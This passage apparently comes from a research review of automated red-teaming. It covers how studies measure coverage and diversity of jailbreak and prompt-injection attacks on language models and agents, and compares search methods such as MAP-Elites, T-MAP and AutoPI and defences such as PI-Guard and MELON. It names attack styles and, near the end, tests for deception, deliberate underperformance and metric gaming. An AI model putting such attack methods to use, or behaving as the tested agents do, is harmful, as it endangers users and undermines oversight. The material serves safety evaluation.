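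Other measures compare the attacks' texts and need no categories. They start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning:

average text distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of successful attacks.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct texts. It divides the table of similarities by the number of texts, then applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the result, which are numbers that here reflect how strongly the texts form groups. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and 50 if there are 50 unrelated texts.

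The results for Models A and B do not include any texts, so the last two rows of this table assume that all successful attacks in a cell use the same text and that texts from different cells have a cosine similarity of 0.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of cells | 2 | 20 |
| Effective number of techniques | 2 | 5 |
| Effective number of risk categories | 2 | 4 |
| Normalised entropy over cells | 0.23 | 1 |
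| Gini-Simpson index over cells | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average text distance | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 20 |

These measures leave out failed attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed. A model with one successful attack in each of the 20 cells would get the same figures as Model B in the first five rows, even though attacks on it succeed only a fifth as often. A diversity figure therefore needs to be reported with a success rate.

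The attacker also affects diversity. When He et al. attacked the same target with different attacker models, normalised entropy over kinds of harmful consequence was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attacker can also inflate text distances by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant opening words, without finding a new way to break the model.

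### Why coverage rises with the number of attempts

The formula for the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts also works for a cell, with *p* as the cell's chance of failing on each independent attempt. Averaging it over all cells gives the coverage a tester should expect:

expected coverage (found vulnerable) after *K* attempts per cell = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* over all cells.

Suppose the rates measured for Models A and B are the true ones. On average, a tester would find 10% of Model B's cells vulnerable with one attempt per cell, 41% with five, and over 99% with 50. For Model A, the figure would be 10% in all three cases, so a tester who made only one attempt per cell would expect the same coverage from both models.

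If a cell counts as vulnerable after at least one successful attack, coverage depends on the number of attempts. A cell where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds has a 5% chance of counting as vulnerable after 50 attempts and a 99% chance after 5,000. With a large enough budget, a model with a tiny chance of failure in every cell would reach 100% coverage. Two coverage figures based on this rule are therefore comparable only if the testers had equal budgets. A threshold such as a 20% success rate reduces the problem, because more attempts make the estimate of each cell's success rate more precise without pushing it steadily upwards.

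Repeated sampling can account for much of a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a highly random setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best method scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but the best jailbreak may have added little to what repetition achieves alone.

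The budget can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One, which makes random surface changes to a prompt, did worse on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. They also developed a way to project success rates to larger budgets. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the rate after 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler projection method. Testers could use such projections to compare studies with different budgets, provided the requests, attacker and judge are the same.

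The same number of attempts can take different amounts of computing with different tools. In Damianakis and Psounis' tests, an attempt took about 0.6 seconds of AI chip time with their own tool and about 14 seconds with a competing tool, because the competing tool's attacker model wrote far more text. They therefore compared success rates at equal chip time, which gave the competing tool 32 attempts per scenario and theirs up to 601.

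### Coverage, diversity and fidelity in Jailbreak-Zero

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, combine several of these ideas. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, give an attacker model a written description of a kind of harm and have it produce thousands of prompts. The descriptions come from the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Each pairing of a category with a language is a cell:

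coverage (found vulnerable) = cells with more than *N* unique successful prompts ÷ all cells × 100%.

The budget is 10,000 prompts per cell and *N* is 1,000, so a cell counts when more than 10% of the prompts are unique successes. A success is unique if it doesn't share too many pairs of neighbouring words with earlier successes. This removes near-copies, but the same trick in fresh wording still counts as new. The main experiments were in English only and used 20,000 prompts per category, with the same 10% threshold. The target model answered each prompt five times, and the prompt counted as a success only if the judge rated all five answers unsafe.

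This kind of coverage can reverse the ranking of Models A and B. Suppose each risk category is one cell, with all five techniques pooled and the uniqueness check left out. Model A fails in 50 of 250 attempts (20%) each for fraud and cyberattacks, and never in the other two categories, so its coverage is 50%. Model B fails in 25 of 250 attempts (exactly 10%) in every category, but the rule requires more than 10%, so its coverage is 0%. One more failure in each category would raise it to 100%.

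Hu and colleagues add two measures because an attacker can raise coverage by repeating one effective strategy or writing gibberish that no real user would type:

diversity = number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over cells;

fidelity = perplexity of real users' prompts ÷ perplexity of the attack prompts, averaged over categories.

A clustering program counts the topics, and the count depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same topic. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The researchers calculate it with GPT-2, a small older model that they trained further on real users' prompts. A fidelity of 0.5 means, roughly, that the attacks are twice as hard to predict as ordinary prompts.

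The table shows how these measures changed as the researchers trained the attacker. The target was always the same version of Llama 3.1.

| Attacker | Categories covered (found vulnerable) | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on its successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on more varied successes | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
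| Trained on varied and realistic successes | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker on its successes raised coverage but made the attacks less varied and less realistic. Choosing more varied training examples nearly doubled the number of topics but covered one fewer category. A developer who wants to know where a model can fail might prefer the second attacker, while one who wants material for training a safer model might prefer the third or fourth.

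Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage can mean either a more effective attacker or a less safe model. In their results, the untrained attacker covered 9 of the 14 categories on Llama 3.1 and 11 on Qwen 2.5, which suggests that Qwen 2.5 is less safe. But training the attacker raised its coverage on Llama 3.1 to 13, a larger change than the difference between the models. Someone who compared the trained attacker on Llama 3.1 with the untrained attacker on Qwen 2.5 would wrongly conclude that Llama 3.1 is less safe.

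The researchers trained the attacker only on the nine categories where it had already passed the threshold. It then passed the threshold in four of the other five. Those four had looked fairly safe in the first test mainly because the attacker was weak.

### Three defences against prompt injection

He and colleagues' tests of prompt injection are a real case in which ranking by success rate gives a different winner than ranking by breadth. Their automated attacker, ASPIRE, plans its own tests against an AI agent. The agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and worked in seven simulated environments, four from the AgentDojo benchmark (including banking and travel) and three from the AgentDyn benchmark (including shopping). Each run had eight rounds of up to 16 tests, for a maximum of 128.

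The researchers counted each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the planted text as one vulnerability if it worked at least once. ASPIRE generates some of these combinations as it runs, so the result is a count rather than a share of a fixed total.

They then repeated the tests with three defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can recognise it. PI-Guard is a classifier that looks for injected instructions. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest that the material is directing it.

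| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities | Working methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 (−7.3%) | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 (−12.5%) | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 (−18.8%) | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the largest number of distinct vulnerabilities. MELON hardly changed the success rate on AgentDojo. No defence reduced the number of working attack methods, so an attacker who knew all six could still use each of them somewhere.

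The difference between 84 and 78 is only six combinations, and another run of the search could change it. The attacker also adapts to each defence, so the three defences did not face the same tests. With Spotlighting, the success rate in AgentDojo's office environment rose from 35.4% to 47.7%. He and colleagues suggest that the markings may have made the planted text easier for the model to read, or that clear refusals may have steered the attacker sooner towards methods that worked. The finding that all six methods worked against every defence is more certain than the ranking of the defences, because one success is enough to show that a method still works.

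### Success rate against breadth in AutoPI

Damianakis and Psounis, of the University of Southern California, found a larger disagreement between attackers. They built AutoPI, an automated attacker that works through a published taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 narrower sub-techniques. Their measure is

technique coverage (found vulnerable) = techniques with at least one successful injection ÷ all techniques.

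The success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one injection worked within the budget. Classes and sub-techniques also have their own success rates. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The main test used 949 AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model. One smaller test used 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, and another used 41 scenarios from a different benchmark, IPI Arena, against the Qwen model.

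The cleanest comparison in the main test is between two ways of running AutoPI. One kept rewriting an attack that already worked fairly well, and succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques. The other tried every sub-technique and then reworked the failures. It succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. Both had the same target, attacker model and limit of 529 attempts per scenario, so the difference comes from the search strategy.

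The developers of a rival attacker, Climbing the Hill, trained it by rewarding successful attacks. With the same amount of computing as AutoPI's broad search, it succeeded even more often, in 84.1% of scenarios. But its successful attacks covered only 21 techniques, and over 99% of those attacks claimed some kind of authority. A developer who trained a model only on these attacks might teach it to resist little besides false claims of authority.

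The 84.1% and the 21 techniques come from runs with different budgets. The researchers measured coverage in a longer run, in which Climbing the Hill had 100 attempts per scenario instead of 41. The extra attempts could only have helped its coverage. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because AutoPI searches through the same taxonomy that the researchers use to score it. To limit this, they had a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, label every successful text without being told which attacker wrote it. They counted a label if at least two of three independent readings agreed.

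They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. Among 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's broad search covered 22.9 techniques on average. PIMiner, the attacker with the slow attempts, covered 20.4, and Climbing the Hill covered 16.5.

The ranking by text distance was less consistent and depended on the embedding model, the software that converts texts into numbers. With one model, AutoPI's successes had an average distance of 0.47 and PIMiner's 0.45. With another, PIMiner's average was 0.53 and AutoPI's was no more than 0.50. Both attackers produced fairly varied texts.

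The smaller tests support much weaker conclusions. The paper reports that AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than its three rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5. Those percentages come from five classes for AutoPI and four, two and one for the others, with only four to six successes per attacker. On IPI Arena, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, the order reversed. Among eight successes from each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner tends to combine about five techniques in one injection, and each counts even if only one made the attack work.

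### Scoring robustness without attacks

All these figures depend partly on the attacker. Li, Chen and Ho (2026) try to avoid this in *GRE Score* by measuring robustness without relying on particular attacks. Their method generates test texts and calculates a margin from the model's refusal scores. They applied it to eight models along five dimensions, including safety and privacy. Its ranking of the models was consistent with one based on attacks, and it ran five to eight times faster.

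A score of this kind could help compare many models quickly, but the margin does not show which techniques would work, and it still depends on the generated texts. The NeurIPS machine learning conference listed *GRE Score* in 2024, so the agreement with attack-based rankings may not hold for current models and attackers.

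## How do automated searches look for many different weaknesses at once?

An automated attacker can succeed often while leaving many techniques untried. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker with the highest success rate, Climbing the Hill, covered ten fewer techniques than AutoPI's broad search. This narrowness usually comes from how attackers learn. In response, some developers have changed the training, and others have made the attacker search a whole grid instead of looking for the single best attack.

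### Why a reward for success narrows the search

Many attacker models learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. Suppose an attacker starts out using two techniques equally often. One works in 30% of attempts and the other in 20%. In a simple version of this training, each round multiplies a technique's share of the attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After *n* rounds,

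share of the better technique = 0.3^*n* ÷ (0.3^*n* + 0.2^*n*).

That gives 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. The attacker's overall success rate rises from 25% to almost 30%, so the training appears to be going well. But the attacker has almost stopped using the other technique, even though the target is still just as vulnerable to it. Real training is more complicated but creates the same pressure. The attacker also earns fewer rewards when it tries something new, because most first attempts fail.

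Damianakis and Psounis give several examples of this narrowing. RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, tends to settle on one pattern. PIMiner learns a set of seven strategies before it attacks, but about 80% of the examples it learns from come from two of them. They also cite a test of Google's ASPIRE in two modes. When it only refined attacks that already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, it succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

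OpenAI ran into the problem while developing GPT-Red, a model that attacks the company's other models so that they can learn to resist. GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models train at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In a typical prompt injection task, the attacker controls one item, such as an email or a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version works and obeys the rules of the task, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's work.

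In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Self-play may not prevent this. A strategy stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it, but the attacker may then move to another, with little variety at any given moment. The researchers therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack, which gave the attacker an incentive to find each defender's particular weakness.

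Wallace and colleagues checked whether this worked by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and replaying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted to its targets. The failures are weaker evidence that it used different techniques, since a detail of wording can also make an attack fail on another model.

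Wallace and colleagues call the finished model's attacks strongly diverse, but they base this on reading the attacks, not on a coverage figure. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84% of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. These success rates don't show how many techniques either side used. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

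Google DeepMind's automated attacker earns rewards for fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not for new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite the company's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). New wordings are a poor target because they are easy to produce, and RL-Hammer's developers found that attackers tend to exploit rewards for diversity. To reward new techniques, a developer must be able to tell when two attacks use the same one. Google DeepMind has not published the categories it uses or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't judge how well its approach works.

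Another option is to vary what the attacker asks for. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods usually achieved diversity or effectiveness, but rarely both. Their method, also from OpenAI, first generates a varied set of goals and then trains an attacker to achieve them. Varied goals widen the range of harms covered, but an attacker could still pursue them all with the same technique, so the researchers also rewarded variety in style, measured with embeddings.

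### How MAP-Elites works

In all these methods, one attacker learns from all its successes together, so a strong technique can crowd out a weaker one. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015 as a general search method, avoids this by making each attack compete only with others in the same cell. The name is short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The elites are the best solutions found so far, and "phenotypic" means that the archive sorts them by their observable features. Applied to red teaming, the method works like this:

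1. Choose the descriptors, which are the features that define the grid, such as technique and risk category.
2. Write a few starting attacks, test them on the target model, and store each one in its cell with its score.
3. Pick one of the stored attacks.
4. Alter it, for example by asking a language model to rewrite it for a different harm.
5. Test the new attack and score the result.
6. Find the cell where the new attack belongs. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it beats the attack already there. Otherwise, discard it.
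7. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Here is an invented example with two techniques, three risk categories and scores from 0 to 1. The archive starts with two attacks:

| | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.6 | empty | empty |
| False authority | empty | 0.3 | empty |

The program picks the role-play attack for fraud and rewrites it to ask for harassment. The new attack scores only 0.2, but its cell is empty, so the program stores it in the archive.

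Next, the program picks the fraud attack again and rewrites it as a false claim of authority that asks for help with a cyberattack. This version scores 0.5, so it replaces the attack already in that cell, which scored 0.3.

The program then picks the attack it has just stored and turns it into a role-play attack for fraud. The result scores 0.4. That cell already holds an attack with a score of 0.6, so the program discards the new one. The archive now looks like this:

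| | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.6 | empty | 0.2 |
| False authority | empty | 0.5 | empty |

The share of cells filled has risen from 33% to 50%, and the quality-diversity score from 0.9 to 1.3. A search that kept only the best attack overall would have discarded all three new ones, because none of them scored above 0.6. The harassment attack is too weak to be much use yet, but the program can pick it later and improve it. The second update shows how a strong attack in one cell can help the search in another. Munshi and colleagues used this method to fill the 625-cell grid in *Manifold of Failure*.

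### From stored prompts to trained attackers

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to language models in a method called Rainbow Teaming. They drew up a grid of risk categories and attack styles, such as role-play or emotional manipulation. A developer can read the resulting archive of prompts to see which combinations worked.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a similar grid to train attacker models instead of only collecting prompts. Once trained, an attacker can write new prompts without another long search. Their grid has 154 cells, which pair Llama Guard's 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles. Ten of the styles resemble those in Rainbow Teaming, and the other is an undisguised request.

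In each training step, the program picks a cell and tells the attacker which style and risk category to use. Its reward is

reward = probability of the right risk category × probability of the right style × harmfulness of the response.

Judge models estimate all three numbers. Suppose an attack gets a response with a harmfulness of 0.9, and has a 0.9 probability of being in the right category but a 0.1 probability of using the right style. The reward is the product, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. An attack with a harmfulness of 0.6 and a 0.9 probability for both category and style gets a reward of about 0.49. The attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating the same technique in every cell.

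Wang and colleagues also split the work among four attackers, each responsible for some of the attack styles. They divided the grid by style because a style usually transfers easily from one kind of harm to another. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles according to what each attacker tends to produce. The attackers train partly on prompts from a larger version of the archive, which stores several prompts per cell.

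The attackers are versions of the small model GPT-2. The researchers tested them on GPT-2 itself, on openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with up to 70 billion parameters, and on the commercial models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. The method improved the quality-diversity score by about 26% and the share of cells filled by about 28% compared with earlier ways of training attackers.

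The 28% gain is in the share of cells tested, not the share found vulnerable. The comparison also favours the new method, because its training rewarded attacks for matching the cells that the researchers then counted, while the earlier methods used no such reward. The results are good evidence that attackers can learn to cover a given grid, but weaker evidence about whether those attackers would also look more varied on a different one.

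### Attacks that agents have to carry out

An agent can agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out, perhaps because it calls a tool incorrectly. *T-MAP* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, UCLA and the company DeepAuto.ai, therefore scores what an agent does as well as what it writes. Its judge sorts attempts into four levels: the agent refuses, its tool calls produce an error, it does part of the harm, or it does all of it, which the researchers call a realised attack.

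The grid pairs eight risk categories, such as data leakage and property loss, with eight attack styles. In each round, the program picks a cell that already holds a successful attack and a target cell chosen at random from all 64. One model analyses why the first cell's attack worked and why the target cell's attack fell short. A second model uses this analysis to write a new attack for the target cell. It also uses a record of which tool calls have succeeded or failed after one another, to avoid sequences that tend to fail.

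In the main test, the target was a GPT-5-mini agent with access to one of five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser or a file system. The search had 300 attempts with each set, fewer than five per cell on average. The researchers then scored the best attack in each cell. Their "attack realization rate" therefore measures coverage, the share of cells found vulnerable, meaning that the agent carried out all of the harm at least once.

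| Search method | Cells found vulnerable (realised attack) | Cells where the agent refused |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Repeated independent prompts | 10.0% | 63.1% |
| Refining each cell's own attack | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Evolution modelled on Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| *T-MAP* | 57.8% | 12.5% |

Borrowing from successful cells seems to help a lot. The version modelled on Rainbow Teaming, which borrows in this way but doesn't analyse what the agent did, found about twice as many vulnerable cells as refining each cell separately. Adding the analysis and the record of tool calls raised the number again. Removing the record lowered the share of cells found vulnerable from 58.4% to 45.7%, and removing the analysis lowered it to 49.8%.

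Results also differed widely between tools, which the averages don't show. The new search found 84.4% of cells vulnerable when the agent had access to a file system, but only 37.5% with a web browser. The method modelled on Rainbow Teaming found 71.9% and 3.1% respectively, so most of its failures were with the more difficult tools.

The researchers also attacked nine models in the code execution environment, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new search found more vulnerable cells than the alternatives on all nine. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 carried out more of the attacks. All these tests ran in isolated environments without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real products have, so the same attacks might fail in practice. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings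 on 96 examples, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

A rewritten prompt may no longer use the technique its author intended, which makes it hard to place in a grid. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, avoids this by evolving a short description of the attack instead of its text. The description lists a main strategy, sometimes a second strategy, a way of disguising the text, and a persona. A program uses templates to turn the description into a prompt. A change might swap one strategy for another, but the new description still lists the attack's strategy and disguise, so a developer can see what changed.

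The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six options for disguising the text (including none) and six ranges of prompt length. Mitra ran the search on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. All six strategies worked on Devstral. On GPT-4o-mini, hypothetical scenarios and prompts that imitate a longer conversation worked when combined with disguised text. Gemini was also vulnerable to imitated conversations, and its other weakness was to disguised direct requests.

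No attack clearly succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score for every strategy was 0.4, which meant an ambiguous reply. When every attack gets the same score, no altered attack can beat the one already stored, so the search cannot identify improvements. Mitra suggests that a larger budget might produce a different result. A more detailed scoring system might too, since the judge mostly looked for phrases that signal a refusal and could not distinguish a slightly helpful reply from a useless one. It misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies.

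The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 rounds. Mitra interprets this as a sign that the budget was large enough for a grid this small. But some empty cells may be impossible to fill. The templates and the disguise largely determine a prompt's length, so a short strategy may never produce a prompt in the longest range. An empty cell could then result from the grid's design rather than from anything about the model.

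All the attacks also used the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request. This was a sensible precaution, but the experiment therefore measures breadth across techniques and not across harms. The results are best read as a demonstration that the method produces readable maps, and they are weak evidence about current models.

### The problem with deciding what counts as different

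All these grids require someone to decide what counts as different before the search begins. An attack that works in a way nobody anticipated still goes into one of the existing cells. If it scores lower than the attack already there, the program discards it, and the tester may never learn that it was new. In the invented example, two role-play attacks for fraud could exploit different weaknesses, but the archive would keep only one.

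A grid can also make similar attacks look varied. *T-MAP* warns that a search could fill most of its archive with the same sequence of tool calls in different styles. To check for this, the researchers counted the distinct sequences that led to realised attacks. Their search found an average of 21.8 per set of tools, compared with 12.8 for the method modelled on Rainbow Teaming. Its stored prompts were also less alike in wording and meaning.

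But the same figures show a good deal of repetition. On average, 37 of the 64 cells held a realised attack, but there were only about 22 distinct sequences, so at least 15 of those cells must have repeated a sequence found in another cell. Some of this repetition may not distort the measurement, because the same sequence can cause different harms. An agent that reads a file and then sends an email might leak a password in one case and medical records in another. But a developer who wants to block dangerous tool use might have only about 22 patterns to deal with instead of 37.

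A search can avoid a fixed grid by letting groups form as it runs. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a program that sorts prompts into "species" by similarity. The program usually picks two prompts from the same species and combines or alters them. When the search stops making progress, it picks prompts from different species instead, and it stops using any species that has not improved for some time. It can hold a prompt unlike all the others in a separate pool until similar ones turn up, so nobody has to name the prompt's category in advance.

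Someone still has to choose how to measure similarity between prompts. Shelar and Desell compared a measure based on embeddings with one based on a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other. They also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. In leader-follower grouping, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. Density-based grouping links prompts through chains of close neighbours, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even when A and C have little in common.

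The choice of measure had a large effect on how prompts were grouped into species. On a collection of 3,139 prompts, embeddings produced species that mostly stuck to one topic, while logical implication with density-based grouping produced a few very large species that mixed topics. The same difference appeared in the full search, which the researchers ran ten times for each combination of measure and grouping method, with 2,000 attempts per run. With density-based grouping, both measures led to similarly high scores, but the high-scoring prompts remained spread across the starting topics with embeddings and were mostly variations on a few of those topics with logical implication.

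None of the combinations solved the original problem. The highest-scoring prompts became more alike in meaning during every version of the search, and keeping more species did not reliably make them more varied. Density-based grouping had somewhat higher typical scores than leader-follower grouping, but ten runs were too few to establish a real advantage. Both measures compare only the text of the prompts, and Shelar and Desell point out that prompts with different text don't necessarily make the model behave differently.

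A tester who removes the grid therefore still has to decide what counts as similar, and that decision is less visible than a choice of categories. Removing the grid also makes results harder to compare, because the species in one run may not match those in another. Damianakis and Psounis argue for a shared taxonomy for this reason. A tester could combine the two approaches by searching without a grid and then sorting the successful attacks into a published taxonomy, much as Damianakis and Psounis did when they labelled the output of rival attackers. Attacks that fit no category would show where the taxonomy needs a new one.

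## What does a systematic search find that a hunt for single failures misses, and the reverse?

A tester with a fixed budget can spread attempts across a grid or concentrate them where attacks seem likely to work. Suppose the budget is 1,000 attempts and the grid has 20 cells. Fifty attempts per cell give a 92% chance of finding a weakness that works one time in 20, whichever cell it is in. For a weakness that works one time in 1,000, the chance is 5%. Someone who puts all 1,000 attempts into the right cell raises that to 63% but learns nothing about the other 19.

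These figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. In practice attackers learn from their failures, so the figures understate the benefit of concentrating. Hu and colleagues add that as models become safer, a search with limited compute may have to give up some variety to gain coverage.

### Four search methods with 15,000 queries each

Munshi and colleagues ran a systematic search and several targeted ones, each with 15,000 queries per model. A language model rated every prompt for indirectness and claimed authority, each on a 25-step scale, and the two scales formed a grid of 625 cells. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored each reply for ten kinds of harm, and only the highest score counted. The grid therefore shows which ways of framing a request draw harmful replies, but not which kinds of harm those replies contain.

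The systematic search was MAP-Elites, which keeps the best attack for each cell. It started from 100 varied prompts, and half of its alterations were designed to move a prompt along one of the two scales. The main alternatives search for a successful attack on one target at a time. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. TAP tries several rewrites at each step and drops the weakest. The researchers also ran a random search.

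| Search method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Llama-3-8B: vulnerable | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | GPT-OSS-20B: vulnerable | GPT-5-Mini: filled | GPT-5-Mini: vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 | 452 | 0 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 | 366 | 0 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 | 188 | 0 |
| Random | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 56 | 0 |

The table leaves out a fifth method, GCG, which uses the target model's internal workings to optimise an attack. The published figures for GCG on Llama-3-8B contradict each other, because they show it filling 45 cells (7.2% of the grid) but finding 173 vulnerable ones.

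On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the cells and PAIR 61.4%, a difference of only ten cells. The choice of scales is one likely reason. After a refusal, an attacker model often makes the request more hypothetical or claims more authority, so PAIR probably moved around this grid as a side effect. It filled between 366 and 395 cells on all three models, which suggests that its spread depends more on how it rewords prompts than on the target. The gap might be much wider on a grid of languages or tools, which PAIR is less likely to vary.

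The gap in vulnerable cells is larger, with 370 for MAP-Elites and 291 for PAIR. PAIR reached 93 cells where its best attack stayed below the danger threshold, compared with 24 for MAP-Elites. PAIR isn't designed to return to a cell it has passed through, whereas MAP-Elites keeps searching for a stronger attack to replace the one stored in each cell.

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 168 more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many vulnerable ones. Their ranking therefore depends on whether coverage means the share of cells tested or the number of vulnerable cells found. The result also suggests that a grid search does not always explore more widely. MAP-Elites left 398 cells empty, many of them for very indirect requests, and PAIR must have filled at least 168 of those. Munshi and colleagues do not report how many of PAIR's 73 vulnerable cells were ones MAP-Elites left empty, so a developer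 who ran only MAP-Elites might have missed some vulnerabilities.

No method passed the threshold on GPT-5-Mini, and every method's highest score was exactly 0.50. This is probably because the scoring gives equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their confidence, so a reply that both judges vote "safe" can't score above 0.5. Perhaps neither judge ever called a reply unsafe, in which case the hundreds of scores just below 0.5 were not near misses. On this model, the systematic search's advantage is that it left a fuller record of failed attempts, testing 452 cells compared with 366 for PAIR.

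It is hard to tell how much of this is luck, because the main results don't include the variation between runs. In a smaller test, the researchers ran MAP-Elites three times on each of five other models, with 3,000 queries per run. The number of vulnerable cells averaged 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The ten-cell gap is too small to support any conclusion, and if results for Llama-3-8B vary as much as those for Mistral Large 3, even the gap between 370 and 291 could be due to chance.

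A map can also show what a defence changes if the reader looks at the number of vulnerable cells as well as their share of the filled cells. Munshi and colleagues put a program in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrites prompts according to safety principles. The share of filled cells that were vulnerable fell from 93.9% to 91.5%, which the researchers describe as a modest reduction. But the search now filled only 18.7% of the grid, so the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to about 107. Some of the newly empty cells may still be vulnerable to an attack the search did not find.

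### What a coverage rule adds and what it costs

Wei and colleagues compared their automated system with three human experts who had the same number of queries. The testers looked for six kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-OSS-20B: gaming a measure of success, deception, leaking data, deliberate underperformance, misuse of tools, and misleading reasoning.

| Method | Distinct weaknesses found | Categories with at least one (of 6) |
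|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' system | 47 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 | 6 |
| Published attack templates | 18 | 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 |

The system found almost four times as many weaknesses as the experts and twice as many as AdvPrompter, but the difference in breadth is much smaller. The experts missed only one category, misleading reasoning, and even the fixed templates found weaknesses in all six categories. Using the same number of queries also doesn't mean equal effort, since the system can run about 120 tests a minute. The totals depend on what counts as a separate weakness, which is harder to decide for deception than for a crash in ordinary software.

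A second experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares the system with altered versions of itself. Normally the system has to find a weakness in at least 80% of the categories (five of the six). Without this rule, it still found 44 weaknesses, compared with 47 under the rule, but all 44 were in two categories. A developer who looked only at the totals would think the two searches had done about equally well.

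The same numbers show that spreading the search across categories misses weaknesses within them. With the rule in place, no two categories together contained more than 21 weaknesses, while without it, two categories contained 44. If the researchers counted in the same way both times, the concentrated search found at least 23 weaknesses in those two categories that the balanced one did not. The 47 weaknesses are therefore far from a complete list, even for the categories where the system did best.

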